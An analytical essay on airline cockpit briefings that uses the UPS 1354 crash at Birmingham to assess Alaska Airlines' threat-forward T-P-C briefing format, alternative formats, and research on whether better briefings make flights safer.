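The pilots apparently learned of the closure from the airport's recorded broadcast, at about 4:20. The captain, who was the pilot flying, said, "Localizer one eight, it figures." The first officer replied that they were also "a little heavy". The broadcast gave a cloud base of 1,000 feet. The underlying weather observation included a remark that the base varied between 600 and 1,300 feet, but controllers left this out of the broadcast. UPS's system also automatically removed such remarks from the reports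 it sent to pilots. In *Flight Crew Factors*, a presentation to the NTSB, Wilson put the actual base at about 350 feet.

Before the descent, the captain briefed a "profile approach". In this method, the flight management computer calculates a steady slope, here from 2,300 feet above sea level down to 1,200 feet, and the autopilot follows it. If the pilots cannot see the runway at 1,200 feet, they must go around (break off the approach and climb away). In the older method, called "dive and drive", the pilots descend in steps, level off at 1,200 feet and can fly on at that height for a while, looking for the runway.

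The first officer entered the approach into the computer, but an old leg running direct to the airport remained in the route. The computer included that leg, which made the route far too long and the slope far too high. According to the NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014), the captain should have asked for a route check and the first officer should have made one, but neither did. The computer displayed a message about a break in the route, and an indicator showed the aircraft well below the slope, even though both pilots knew they were high.

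The aircraft reached the start of the final descent at 2,500 feet, but the autopilot did not begin to follow the slope. The captain switched to a mode that holds whatever rate of descent the pilot selects. He chose 700 feet per minute, then 1,000, then 1,500, which Wilson describes as twice the normal rate. In effect he was flying a dive and drive approach. He did not announce the change of mode. The first officer was busy with the landing checklist and noticed it several seconds later, shortly before the captain increased the rate to 1,500.

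UPS's rules required a go-around if the aircraft was descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute when less than 1,000 feet above the airport, but the captain kept the rate at 1,500. The first officer made the required callout at 1,000 feet above the airport, and he answered that the "DA", or decision altitude, was 1,200 feet. Eleven seconds later the aircraft passed through that altitude without levelling off, and she made neither of the callouts due there. Both pilots were probably looking out of the windows. About 250 feet above the ground, an automatic "sink rate" caution sounded and the captain slowed the descent. He reported the runway in sight a few seconds later, but the aircraft hit trees about five seconds after that.

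The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the crew continued an unstabilised approach and failed to monitor their altitude. Contributing factors included the crew's failure to check the computer, the captain's failure to say what he was doing when the autopilot did not follow the slope, the missed callouts, the first officer's fatigue, and the pilots' expectation that they would leave the cloud at 1,000 feet.

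### Two readings of the briefing

In Loudon and Moriarty's view, the captain "ticked all the required boxes" in his briefing before the descent but didn't discuss any relevant threat or countermeasure. They considered the threats to be fatigue, a seldom-flown approach at night, a short runway with limited lighting and an unpredictable cloud base.

The remark about ticked boxes is Loudon and Moriarty's own, although Stuart Lau attributes it to the investigators in AIN's *Threat-forward In-flight Briefings Are Smart and Safe*. None of the NTSB's 30 findings assesses the captain's approach briefing. The board instead criticized the pilots for neither briefing again nor abandoning the approach when the autopilot later failed to follow the slope, which left them with "different expectations of the approach being flown". It therefore asked the FAA to ensure that airlines' procedures require crews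 to brief again whenever an approach they have briefed changes.

The first officer had prepared for a profile approach, in which the autopilot follows a slope and the pilots decide at 1,200 feet whether to continue. The captain had switched to a method in which the pilots level off at 1,200 feet. But he still called that height the decision altitude, the old plan's term, so he too may not have fully adjusted to the new method. The confusion took up the first officer's time when she had little to spare. It doesn't explain why the aircraft kept descending, because under both methods the pilots weren't allowed to go below 1,200 feet without the runway in sight.

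The two readings are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. Even a good threat briefing before the descent would have described a profile approach that the captain later abandoned. A second briefing would have had to fit into the descent from 2,500 to 1,200 feet, which took less than two minutes at the rates he selected. He could have announced the change of mode in one sentence, but the crew would have had to go around before they could properly discuss a new plan.

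### What a threat-forward briefing could have changed

| What went wrong | What the crew knew before the descent | What a threat-forward briefing could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | They had discussed being tired | A greater readiness to go around |
| An approach they seldom flew | They knew which approach it was | Closer monitoring, or a plan to wait for the long runway |
| Cloud lower than reported | They had a reported base of 1,000 feet, without the remark that it varied | A plan for still being in cloud at 1,200 feet |
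| An unchecked route in the computer | Nothing, since neither pilot noticed the problem | A reminder to check the route |
| An unannounced change of mode | Nothing, since it happened later | An agreement to go around if the autopilot did not follow the slope |
| Descent below 1,200 feet | The limit, which the captain later repeated | Emphasis on callouts that were already compulsory |

A threat-forward briefing might have helped most with the cloud. If the pilots had levelled off at 1,200 feet above sea level, roughly 450 feet above the ground, they would probably still have been in cloud, because its base was at about 350 feet. If they had expected this, they would have had more reason to watch the altimeter instead of looking outside. They had not received the remark about the variable base, but the forecast was poor enough to require an alternate airport, so they had some reason to doubt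 the broadcast.

The crew could also have waited about 15 minutes for the long runway to reopen. The broadcast omitted the reopening time, but the notice in their paperwork included it. If they had asked what made this arrival risky, they might have checked the notice again.

The pilots did mention several threats. Extracts from the cockpit recording in Fear of Landing's *UPS 1354 and the unforgiving nature of flight* (2014) show the first officer saying before departure that she had felt very tired when her alarm went off. The captain agreed, and they complained about rest rules and the company's priorities. During the flight, they complained about the lack of approach options and about controllers leaving them too high. The NTSB concluded that this kind of conversation distracted them from the signs that the computer's route was wrong. They noticed some of the threats but didn't agree on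 what to do about them. Loudon and Moriarty's demand for countermeasures is therefore at least as important as their demand that crews name threats.

The same problem could affect the fatigue briefing that the NTSB recommended. The first officer had a sleep debt of about nine hours by the previous morning, and according to Werfelman, the captain did not respond to her remark by discussing whether she was fit to fly. UPS would have taken her off duty immediately if she had reported fatigue. But if a review held her responsible for the fatigue, the airline would have deducted the missed time from her sick leave. The pilots' union also objected to the note that the airline put in a pilot's file after a fatigue call. A question from the captain might have prompted her to report, but she would still have faced the note and the possible loss of sick leave.

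UPS disputed that fatigue played a role. According to Flying, a spokesman said that the captain had not flown in 10 days and that the first officer had been off for eight of the previous ten. The claim about the captain was wrong, because he was off duty only from 5 to 12 August, worked early on 13 August, and then flew two legs with the first officer before the accident flight. The days off are weak evidence of rest for the first officer, who investigators found had slept too little during them. The evidence of fatigue is weaker for the captain, who had taken several steps to sleep, and the NTSB concluded only that fatigue "may have been present" in his case.

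The captain's training record suggests another explanation. He had performed poorly on nonprecision approaches several times in training, and the NTSB considered his errors that night consistent with this record, although AIN's *NTSB Points To Unstable Approach in UPS A300 Crash* (2014) describes the accident as one that could have happened to any two professional pilots in those conditions. UPS pilots usually had only one chance a year to practise such approaches. More practice might have helped him more than a better briefing. UPS had also not activated an automatic "minimums" callout, which would have sounded about 20 seconds before the impact regardless of how the crew had briefed.

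### Alaska Airlines' review

After the crash, Alaska Airlines reviewed its own briefings and judged them equally inadequate. It then searched four sets of safety data for a link between briefings and later trouble: pilot training records, voluntary pilot reports, aircraft recorder data, and observations from its cockpit audit (LOSA).

Loudon and Moriarty report a clear connection between the quality and content of briefings and the crew errors and undesired aircraft states that followed, a result they call "astonishing". They also found that the briefings pilots gave differed from those their airline required. Some crews skipped required items that seemed irrelevant. Others covered every item, then realised in a debriefing that they had spent their time on the wrong subjects.

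Their article gives no underlying figures, such as the number of flights or how much more often errors followed a poor briefing. It also doesn't say how the briefings were graded. Loudon and Moriarty's *Briefing better*, an earlier version of the article, omits the same information.

The four sources also differ in how well they could reveal such a link. Aircraft recorders of this kind store speeds, heights and settings, but not what the pilots said. Analysts could not easily match these recordings to the audits, because a LOSA omits dates and flight numbers. The link therefore probably came from the audits, the training records or the pilots' reports. Pilots tend to file reports when something has gone wrong, which leaves few uneventful flights for comparison. Audit observers write up a flight once they know how it ended, so they could judge the briefing more harshly if it ended badly. As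 with Merritt and Klinect's similar finding from the LOSA Archive, the link may exist simply because skilled crews both brief and fly better.

The airline's analysts told Loudon and Moriarty that they had either "bad pilots or bad policy", and the two captains believed the policy was at fault. Widespread noncompliance suggests a problem with the procedure, since an airline is unlikely to have hired that many careless people. A more direct test would have been to use the data to compare errors between crews who recited the full list and crews who skipped parts of it. If both groups made as many errors, the list was probably doing little good, but if the full reciters made fewer, the airline might have gained more by persuading the others to comply. The article does not report this comparison, so the case for "bad policy" rests mostly on the captains' judgment and on what pilots said in debriefings.

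### The argument against recitation

Loudon and Moriarty argue against standard briefings from four premises: required lists keep growing, crews have limited attention, pilots stop listening to words they repeat on every flight, and one pilot does most of the talking. If all four are true, a recited briefing can take a lot of time without preparing the crew for the flight ahead.

The claim about growing lists is easy to believe. Loudon and Moriarty say that airlines spent years adding items that seemed "too important not to discuss", and that most of the carriers they spoke to had similar briefings. They give no item counts, but the aftermath of Birmingham shows how the growth can happen. The NTSB responded to one accident by asking for fatigue to be briefed before every overnight departure, a sensible request that makes the list longer. But an airline could shorten an overgrown list without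 changing to a different kind of briefing.

Limited attention mattered at Birmingham, but mainly in the last two minutes. The first officer was finishing a checklist when the captain changed the autopilot mode, and she had to work out for herself what he had done. He then increased the descent rate to twice normal, which left her less time for her callouts, and she was probably looking out for the runway as well. The briefing had ended well before then, so its length did not reduce the attention she had for these tasks. Although a long briefing could have buried the important points among unimportant ones, the captain remembered the most important number in a standard approach briefing, 1,200 feet. He repeated it 11 seconds before descending through it, but failed to act on it.

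Alaska's experience supports the claim about repetition, since Loudon and Moriarty report that crews often briefed by rote. The Birmingham crash is a poor example of this because the pilots seldom flew nonprecision approaches, so much of the briefing's content was unfamiliar even though they knew the format. A threat-forward briefing can also become routine. In AeroSafety World's *Systemizing the Threat Forward Briefing*, Kimberly Perkins and Bobbi Wells report that even supporters concede some pilots may read examples mechanically off the cards airlines provide. The new briefing would then have the same fault as the one it replaced, though perhaps less often, because the weather and the runway change from flight to flight.

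The premise that one pilot does the talking fits Birmingham best. Loudon and Moriarty describe a captain who talked at length, and the investigators found that he later changed the approach without telling the first officer. A first officer who had helped plan the approach might have questioned a descent of 1,500 feet per minute sooner. Perkins and Wells cite research in which about three-quarters of pilots held back a safety concern each year because the captain had set a negative tone. But the published extracts from Birmingham don't suggest a hostile captain. The two pilots chatted and agreed with each other for much of the flight. A more interactive briefing would have needed to get them to check each other's work as well as talk more.

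Even if all four premises hold, they show only that long, recited briefings are weak. Showing that threat-forward briefings work better would require comparing crews trained in different ways.

### Choosing the example afterwards

One crash, chosen after the event, is weak evidence about briefings in general. Many crews have recited a standard list and landed safely, but people rarely write about those flights. Some crews have presumably briefed their threats well and still got into trouble. To estimate the effect of a briefing, researchers would need to compare how often each outcome follows each kind of briefing on similarly difficult flights.

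Hindsight also makes the important threats look more obvious than they were. Before the descent, the pilots faced darkness, fatigue, low cloud, a heavy aircraft, a short runway and an approach they rarely flew. The first officer's remark about weight suggests she was thinking about stopping on the short runway. If the crew had briefed that as their main threat, they would have prepared to avoid running off the far end, but they crashed before reaching the runway.

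The accident is better evidence against the narrower claim that a complete standard briefing is enough to keep a crew safe. If Loudon and Moriarty are right that the captain's briefing was complete, the accident refutes that claim. The pilots' conversations about fatigue are similar evidence that it isn't enough for crews to mention a threat without deciding what to do about it.

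## How a threats, plan, considerations briefing works

After its review, Alaska Airlines designed a briefing in which the crew must agree on a countermeasure for every threat they name. The airline calls it T-P-C, for threats, plan and considerations, and its pilots use it before each departure and arrival. Crews now go through most of the old briefing's content in a silent set-up beforehand.

### The procedure

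During the set-up, both pilots get the aircraft and themselves ready, normally without talking. For this step, Loudon and Moriarty list the weather, the notices, the instruments and the flight computer's route. Alaska Airlines' *Re-thinking The Briefing* (2018), a set of notes for other airlines considering the change, adds radio frequencies, flap selection and speeds. All of these must be right, but the airline decided that pilots don't need to read them to each other.

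Loudon and Moriarty justify the silent checks by saying they found no data showing a need for spoken checks of systems that load themselves. That is weaker support than data showing that spoken checks are unnecessary. Cheung (2022), in *How to conduct an AIRBUS Briefing in 2022*, reports the objection that a similar change at Airbus removes a last chance for the crew to cross-check the set-up. A silent check also makes it harder for one pilot to tell whether the other has done it.

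When both pilots are ready, the pilot flying asks, "What are our threats?" The pilot monitoring expects the question and has to prepare an answer. They then discuss each threat and agree on a countermeasure. If the airport has warned of wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction), the notes suggest using full power for take-off, calculating a suitable speed for lifting the nose, and reviewing the escape manoeuvre. Alaska Airlines found that its crews were good at naming relevant threats, but concluded that it had probably not stressed the countermeasures enough in training.

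Next, the pilot flying gives the plan. The airline chose four optional topics for it: the taxi route, the flight route, how to return if something fails, and the aircraft's performance. Two pilots who taxi the same way every day gain nothing by describing the route, but a crew briefs it if one pilot is new to the airport or spots a junction where mistakes are common.

The last step, considerations, is a recap of the main threats, the countermeasures and what the pilot monitoring has to do. According to the notes, most briefings need no recap, but crews should touch on the step every time so that they remember it on a complicated day.

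### Reasons for the four goals

Loudon and Moriarty want the format to be threat forward, interactive, scalable and cognitive. They base some of their reasons on research, but none of it tested briefings.

Threats come first because of primacy, the tendency to remember best what one hears first. Psychologists have often found this effect when people memorise lists, but applying it to briefings is an analogy, because a briefing is a conversation about things the pilots may have to do half an hour later. Loudon and Moriarty also give the more practical reason that threats the crew has already discussed can shape the plan. Pilots who expect to be in cloud at their minimum altitude, for example, will probably plan the go-around in more detail.

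The briefing is interactive because the pilot monitoring is most likely to notice when safety margins shrink. Alaska Airlines' *Why this?* (2015), a paper explaining the change, reports that nearly 70% of mismanaged automation errors in the airline's 2013 audit occurred during descent and approach, and that many involved poor monitoring. This is good evidence that monitoring matters. It is plausible that pilots monitor better after opening a briefing, but these findings don't show it.

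In a 2021 follow-up, Loudon and Moriarty report that one pilots' union had the opposite worry, that having the pilot monitoring name the threats could widen the gap in authority between the pilots. This could happen when the captain is monitoring, because a junior pilot may hesitate to add to the captain's list. The Airbus format partly deals with this by having the pilot flying add threats too.

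A scalable briefing gets longer or shorter depending on the risk and the crew's familiarity with the airport. The case for scaling comes from Alaska's audit data, in which the most glaring briefing errors were omissions. The airline took this to mean that crews thought the list was longer than safety required. However, scaling depends on the crew's judgment, and pilots may underestimate the threats at a familiar airport. Only 3% of the flights in the LOSA Archive had no threats.

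The cognitive goal concerns the recap, which relies partly on recency, the tendency to remember well what one heard last. This is the weakest of the appeals to psychology, because in list experiments the advantage fades quickly once people turn to another task, and pilots have many other tasks between the briefing and the landing. The recap also draws on psychologist Gary Klein's work on how experts decide under pressure.

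### Klein's fire commanders

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about a difficult fire each had commanded. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At more than 80% of these, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. Fewer than 12% showed any sign that the commander had compared options side by side.

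The resulting theory is called recognition-primed decision-making. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), from Klein's company, ShadowBox Training, experts usually match a situation to a prototype rather than to one case they remember. From the match, they know which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what people normally do. If events don't fit those expectations, they look for more information.

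The interviews relied on the commanders' memory and their insight into their own thinking. Klein and colleagues' interviewers first probed for deliberate comparison of options and turned to other explanations only when they could not find it, which makes the low figure for comparison more believable. But the commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives, so the researchers had to infer many of the options.

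Loudon and Moriarty argue that a briefing can "prime" pilots with patterns, so that they recognise trouble and respond sooner. This claim goes well beyond the study, which involved no pilots or briefings. An account of the theory published by the USDA Forest Service attributes pattern matching to the decision-maker's experience, which a two-minute conversation can't supply. More plausibly, a briefing might remind both pilots of a manoeuvre they have practised in the simulator.

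Research on surprise gives the idea more direct support. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment in which Casner and colleagues tested 18 pilots on stalls, wind shear and engine failures at take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly when an event surprised them. Expecting an event clearly helped, but discussing it as one of several possibilities probably creates a weaker expectation.

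### What makes an item specific

Perkins and Wells give a good example in AeroSafety World. The airport's broadcast mentions low-level wind shear, so the crew reviews the wind-shear escape procedure. The item links a current fact about this airport to something the pilots can do before they land. A reminder to "watch the weather" contains neither, so it applies equally to every flight, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the crew had done it.

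Even the wind-shear item is incomplete, because it omits what will trigger the escape and what the second pilot will do. In *Engineering Resilient Safety Behaviour*, Loudon and Moriarty advise pilots to brief as if building a story, with goals, cues and expectations. A complete item would therefore include the threat, the cue that it has arrived, the countermeasure and the person responsible.

OPSGROUP's *The Art of the Threat Based Briefing* gives an example with most of these parts. An approach is steeper than normal, which makes speed harder to control, so the crew decides to set the aircraft up for landing early. The pilot monitoring watches the speed, and they prepare to go around if the approach becomes unstable.

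A countermeasure can be generic even when the threat is real. In Code7700's *OPT for Better Briefings*, the business-jet pilot James Albright recalls some "laughable" first attempts. In one, the threat was low visibility, and the countermeasures were things the crew would presumably have done anyway: use the autopilot and the enhanced vision system, and "employ our superior aviator skills".

### A tenth sunny arrival

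Suppose two pilots are about to land at their home airport for the tenth time this month, on a clear Saturday afternoon. They have set up the aircraft, and the pilot flying asks the other pilot to name the threats.

The pilot monitoring says, "The flying club will be busy on the short parallel runway. If one of their aircraft overshoots the turn towards our side, I'll call it and you go around." The pilot flying agrees and says the plan is a "visual approach to the long runway, same as yesterday, usual exit." Neither has anything to add under considerations.

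The briefing takes about 15 seconds but still contains one complete item, which the pilots would not have needed on a wet day. They leave out the approach frequency because they checked it during the set-up, and the taxi route and wind because neither presents a problem today.

### A night arrival in gusts

Now suppose the same pilots are flying at night to a coastal airport that neither has visited for a year. The wind is from the north-west at 22 knots, gusting to 34, and another crew has reported wind shear near the ground. Controllers are using runway 27, which is 1,900 metres long, and the aircraft needs about 1,500 metres. The wind has been shifting towards the north all evening, so a late change to runway 33 is likely. The approach to runway 27 crosses unlit water, where pilots can easily think they are higher than they are.

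The pilot monitoring names four threats, and the crew agrees on what to do about each.

| Threat | Cue | Countermeasure | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts and wind shear | The wind-shear warning sounds | Escape manoeuvre, which they review now: full power, nose up, flaps and wheels left as they are | Pilot flying flies it; pilot monitoring calls out whether the aircraft is climbing or sinking |
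| Short runway | The wheels are still off the ground at the last painted touchdown marking | Go around | Pilot monitoring calls "go around"; pilot flying does it |
| Dark water before the runway | A third red light appears among the four lights that show the correct slope | Return to the slope, or go around if all four turn red | Pilot monitoring calls the lights; pilot flying corrects |
| Late change to runway 33 | The controller offers it | Accept only if at least 15 miles remain; otherwise decline | Pilot monitoring answers the controller; pilot flying keeps flying |

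The pilot flying then gives the plan: "We'll fly the instrument approach to runway 27. I'll disconnect the autopilot at 1,000 feet to get a feel for the gusts. We'll use maximum automatic braking and roll to the end instead of rushing for an exit. We have fuel for two approaches, and after that we divert."

This time the recap is useful. "If the warning sounds, I fly the escape. You call the red lights and the last marking, and you deal with the controller if they offer 33."

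With 20 miles to go, the controller offers runway 33. The crew can accept under their own limit, but they have to brief again before flying the approach. Runway 33 is 200 metres shorter, the approach passes over a hill, and no radio beam guides the descent. The pilot monitoring asks for a longer route to gain time. Both pilots repeat the silent set-up, including the landing calculation, and the pilot flying asks for the threats again.

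The dark water no longer matters, and the wind is now more closely aligned with the runway. The wind-shear and touchdown items still apply, but there is less runway to spare. The hill needs its own item. The pilot monitoring will read out the minimum height at each step of the descent, and the pilot flying will go around if the aircraft drops below any of these heights.

If the offer had come with eight miles to go, the crew would have declined it and continued without another briefing, because they had already agreed on that response. The crew needs a new briefing when a change makes an agreed cue, countermeasure or duty wrong, or adds a threat for which they have agreed none of these. The UPS captain's unannounced change of descent method at Birmingham would have required one. If there is no time to brief, the crew has to make time by asking for a delay or going around.

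### The rollout and the 84%

Alaska Airlines first had a small group of instructors try the format in a simulator, then showed it to all its instructors and revised it. The airline gave line pilots a training package with video examples and paid them for the extra training. Air New Zealand, which was further along with such a change, warned that it had badly underestimated how its pilots would respond, so Alaska set out to over-communicate. The new briefing took effect on 1 January, apparently in 2016, since the paper explaining it dates from July 2015.

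Several months later, the airline surveyed its pilots about the communication, the training package and their overall impression. Loudon and Moriarty report an 84% approval rating for "the entire process", and in another version of their article they describe the figure as overall satisfaction with the process. It is therefore better evidence of how well the airline handled the change than of whether the briefings worked.

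Loudon and Moriarty don't give the number of respondents. The airline posted the survey on its pilots' web page, and those who chose to answer may not have been typical. The airline had shortened or removed several checklists at the same time, which may have pleased pilots whatever they thought of T-P-C. The result is still encouraging in one respect, because pilots had been skipping parts of the old briefing and are less likely to skip one they approve of.

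### How far the format has spread

By 2021, 30 operators had contacted Loudon and Moriarty about the format. Of those that answered a survey, a quarter had fully adopted the new procedures, half were adopting them and a quarter were in early discussions. Because these operators had sought advice on the format, the proportions are weak evidence about airlines in general. Some described pilots who thought the change was a passing fad, and one had rushed its rollout after repeated delays, leaving too little time to prepare training material.

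*Facing Up to Risks* (Young, 2026) says that "many airlines and other operators" have adopted threat-forward briefings. A blog post from the same year by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, *Might Alaska’s Threat-Forward Briefing enhance your flight crews’ SAFETY AWARENESS*, says that no public information shows any US carrier other than Alaska using T-P-C. It also finds no formal endorsement from ICAO or the Flight Safety Foundation.

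The two claims are compatible if many operators centre their briefings on threats without copying Alaska's exact format. Some have copied it, though. *Effective Briefings*, an article on SKYbrary, mentions other operators that use T-P-C with their own reference cards, and Stuart Lau wrote in AIN in June 2026 that his company had adopted the policy. Nobody seems to have published a count of the operators that use T-P-C.

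### Other formats

Alaska gives its pilots a card with the briefing format, a guide to debriefing and a list of common threats. OPSGROUP offers a memory aid, "C-TWO-F-U", which stands for charts, terrain, weather, operational matters, fuel and "you", a last chance for the other pilot to add something. It also suggests four blunter questions, including whether anything seems weird and whether "you'll do something stupid". These aids help pilots avoid overlooking a whole category of threat, but the crew still has to identify the specific threat, such as a particular hill, and decide what to do about it.

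Airbus announced its format in late 2021. The pilot monitoring begins with the basic facts of the departure, such as the runway and the first cleared altitude, and the pilot flying adds the taxi hazards and anything non-standard. They discuss threats only after this. According to Cheung, the old briefing could take up to ten minutes, much of it repeating the cockpit preparation. Crews no longer have to recite the procedure for an engine failure after take-off, and critics worry that inexperienced pilots will lose a regular chance to refresh their memory of it.

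Albright also puts threats after the plan. His crews used threat-forward briefings for almost a year before he settled on an order of objective, plan, then threats. In his format, the pilot flying states the objective and an initial plan, the pilot monitoring programs the computer, and both study the chart in silence. The pilot flying then briefs whatever is not automatic and asks for the threats. In Code7700's example, the pilot monitoring names low visibility and limited fuel, and proposes two attempts before diverting to Boston, with ground transport for the passengers.

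Albright argues that a crew can't identify the threats until it knows the plan, or choose a plan until it knows the objective. The first point is a weaker objection to T-P-C than it seems, because Alaska's pilots have already set up the approach when they discuss threats. The second point does add something to T-P-C. On a windy day at Teterboro, near New York, Albright remembered that the objective was to get passengers to a meeting in Manhattan, and landed at White Plains instead. The passengers spent an extra 45 minutes in a car but avoided a delay of several hours. A crew that starts by listing the threats of landing at Teterboro could easily overlook the option of landing somewhere else.

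He also describes ending a very short briefing in the simulator by asking his partner for the threats. The partner was surprised by how short it was and had none to offer. T-P-C might have helped, because the pilot monitoring has to prepare an answer beforehand, although a pilot may still not know enough to answer well.

To give pilots more information, Perkins and Wells propose in AeroSafety World an automated threat score that would combine data airlines already collect, such as the weather, mechanical issues, and each pilot's recent flying and experience of the airport. Before a trip, the pilots' devices would show green, yellow or red for each category and for the flight as a whole. The airline could require pilots to acknowledge the result.

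The display would not show which input had raised the score. Perkins and Wells hide it to give individual pilots some anonymity and to keep crews from fixating on one item. Their concern about anonymity is reasonable because pilots often meet less than an hour before the briefing, and few people want to tell a stranger that they are out of practice. A yellow light could make this easier to bring up.

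But anonymity is hard to preserve between two people. If the pilot category is red and one pilot knows their own record is fine, they can guess that the problem is with the other pilot. Hiding the input also removes the detail a crew needs to choose a countermeasure. "Red for weather" could mean ice on the runway or thunderstorms on the route, and the pilots would have to search the paperwork to find out which. The display could show the cause for weather and mechanical faults, which raise no privacy concerns. Perkins and Wells present the score as a theoretical framework and report no trial of it.

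## Whether briefing the threats makes flights safer

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of T-P-C with a standard briefing. Stuart Lau argued for threat-forward briefings in AIN in June 2026, basing his case on Alaska Airlines' review, principles of memory and his own flying. The best evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as whether crews who prepare well also fly well. It gives some reason to think crews can learn to brief better, but much less reason to think better briefings prevent errors.

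### Crews who prepare well

In *Relationship between Mission Preparation and Performance During Combat Mission Training*, Spiker, Nullmeyer and Tourville studied 11 crews of the MC-130P, a U.S. Air Force aircraft that refuels special operations helicopters in flight. Each six-person crew spent three hours refining and briefing a plan, then flew the mission in a simulator for about four hours. The mission included low-level flying at night, a refuelling, an airdrop and a landing at an unsecured airfield. A former MC-130P navigator rated how well each crew prepared, and a psychologist rated how well it performed. The two ratings correlated at .78, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

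The researchers also scored each crew on 12 signs of good preparation, such as setting a timetable, asking how recent the intelligence was and testing the plan with "what if" questions. This score correlated at .71 with the crews' ranking on the mission. One crew decided in advance to speed up if it met enemy defences during the refuelling, which closely resembles an item in a threat-forward briefing.

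Spiker and colleagues report similar correlations from two related studies: .69 for crews of the MH-53J helicopter and .86 for crews of the C-5, a large transport aircraft. The C-5 study is the closest to airline flying because the crews' difficulties came from system failures instead of enemy defences.

With only 11 crews, the true correlation behind the .78 could plausibly be anywhere from about .34 to .94. The results for particular skills are less certain. The two strongest were for situation awareness (.48), which means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next, and time management (.41). Spiker and colleagues judged these with a more lenient significance test because their 11 crews were about a quarter of all those who take this training each year. That is reasonable for conclusions about that group, but not about crews in general. The two main results pass an ordinary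 test, which requires a correlation of about .60 for 11 crews, but these two do not.

The psychologist who rated the missions had also sat in the briefing room and graded the crews' charts. Crews that made a good impression there may have received more lenient ratings later.

Crew skill could also explain the whole correlation, as well as the links between briefings and later problems reported by Merritt and Klinect and by Alaska Airlines. Even if preparation made no difference, a sharp, conscientious crew would tend to ask better questions beforehand and make fewer mistakes in the air.

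In the airline data, delays could also cause both the poor briefings and the errors, because a late inbound aircraft can leave a crew little time to brief and make them rush the departure. The simulator study avoids this problem because its MC-130P crews all had the same three hours and the same mission.

Spiker and colleagues considered whether some crews were simply better than others. They point out that the crew with the worst planning and performance was also the most experienced in several key positions. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it is only one crew, and long experience doesn't guarantee skill. They conclude that researchers need to run experiments that control the amount and kind of planning each crew does.

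### A randomised trial in a simulator

European researchers ran an experiment on a related question for the ESSAI project. In *Enhanced Safety through Situation Awareness Integration in training*, Hoermann, Soll and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 32 pilots from Aero Lloyd, British Airways and Alitalia to two groups of eight crews. Both groups flew one test flight in an Airbus A330 simulator before training and another after. The reference group trained by flying an ordinary simulated airline flight. The other group watched a DVD on situation awareness and threats, did a decision exercise on the ground, flew two training flights and reviewed video of themselves with the trainers.

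The course taught pilots to think ahead to later phases of the flight and to avoid threats instead of waiting to deal with the consequences. The test flights contained obvious and hidden threats, including disruptive passengers, high terrain and bad weather. An instructor and a human factors expert marked the crews' behaviour against a list prepared in advance.

Most of the trained crews went from understanding their situation to predicting how it would develop, while the reference crews did not get past understanding it. The difference was especially clear in their briefings. Both groups got better at managing threats, but the trained group's additional gain was not statistically significant. Hoermann and colleagues conclude that crews can also learn to manage threats through conventional simulator training.

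The trained pilots also rated their own and their colleagues' threat management more highly after the course, and on this measure the difference between the groups was significant. But they had just spent a day learning about threat management, so the observers' marks deserve more weight.

The missing gain doesn't show that the course failed. Hoermann and colleagues estimate that their trial had a 30% to 50% chance of overlooking a real difference, and both groups performed well from the start, which left little room for improvement. But the comparison also favoured the course in some ways. The trained crews had two to three extra hours of instruction. They were also scheduled for two training flights, while the reference crews were scheduled for one, although Hoermann and colleagues describe the groups' simulator sessions as otherwise identical. Observers who knew which crews had taken the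 course could also have marked them more generously.

ESSAI is the best evidence that training can improve briefings, but it is weaker evidence that the flight afterwards goes better. It also can't show which part of the course helped, and it did not test whether crews should discuss threats first.

### Teaching anticipation more cheaply

Simulators are expensive, so a NASA-led team tried teaching pilots online. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues gave 38 US airline pilots a tutorial on monitoring a descent and tested them before it and again two days after. The average score on 15 multiple-choice questions rose from 53.9% to 80.0%, and 37 of the 38 pilots improved. Scores rose most on core concepts that the pilots were unlikely to have met before (about 34 percentage points) and least on communication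 (17 points), although they rose 31.5 points on four communication questions about a larger role for the pilot monitoring.

The questions covered what the tutorial had just taught, so a large gain is unsurprising. The pilots also had to write a briefing, which is closer to their work. Peterson, Baron and colleagues describe this task in *Scenario-Based Task Design for Airline Pilot Anticipatory Behaviors*. Each pilot looked through information about an arrival at Raleigh-Durham or Oklahoma City, then listed the three most important things to tell the other pilot, followed by the next two. Air traffic control then changed the arrival, and the pilot listed how this affected the flight.

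Billman and colleagues report that the briefings improved after the tutorial and that pilots more often mentioned a threat emerging at the airport, but they give no figures for this. A separate paper, *Measuring Anticipatory Monitoring Skills Using a Crew Briefing Task* (2025), covers the task.

The study had no control group, so practice could explain part of the improvement. At both airports, a strong tailwind led controllers to change the landing runway. A pilot who had met this problem in the first test had reason to mention the wind in the second, with or without a tutorial. Billman and colleagues acknowledge that the first test may have taught the pilots something, and they hoped to run a version with two tests and no tutorial. They consider it most important to find out whether the gains carry over to a simulator.

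In *Effects of Online Training on Aircrew Monitoring Behaviors*, Potter (2011) observed US Coast Guard helicopter pilots in a simulator. One group took a 20-minute online course in monitoring, while another spent 20 minutes reading an article on aviation safety. The pilots then flew instrument approaches as part of their normal duties, and Potter used video to count specific behaviours, such as callouts. The trained pilots' behaviour improved, which is encouraging for such a short course, but the course taught monitoring rather than briefing.

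Tuccio (2013), in *Collaborative Audio Transcription and Repair as a Method for Novice Pilots*, taught pairs of novices to brief an approach with a focus on reducing risk. The pairs transcribed the audio of a scenario and then "repaired" the transcript. Experts rated their briefings more highly after the exercise than before. As in the NASA study, practice may account for some of the gain, and the experts rated the briefings rather than the flights.

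*Examining the Perception and Effectiveness of a System Awareness Briefing* (Winter, Milner and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of a different sort of briefing. Student pilots flew a simulated light aircraft on autopilot, and every five minutes half of them went through a set list that included the next waypoint, the autopilot's mode and the fuel. After 43 minutes the researchers blacked out the displays and asked the pilots for the values of ten instruments.

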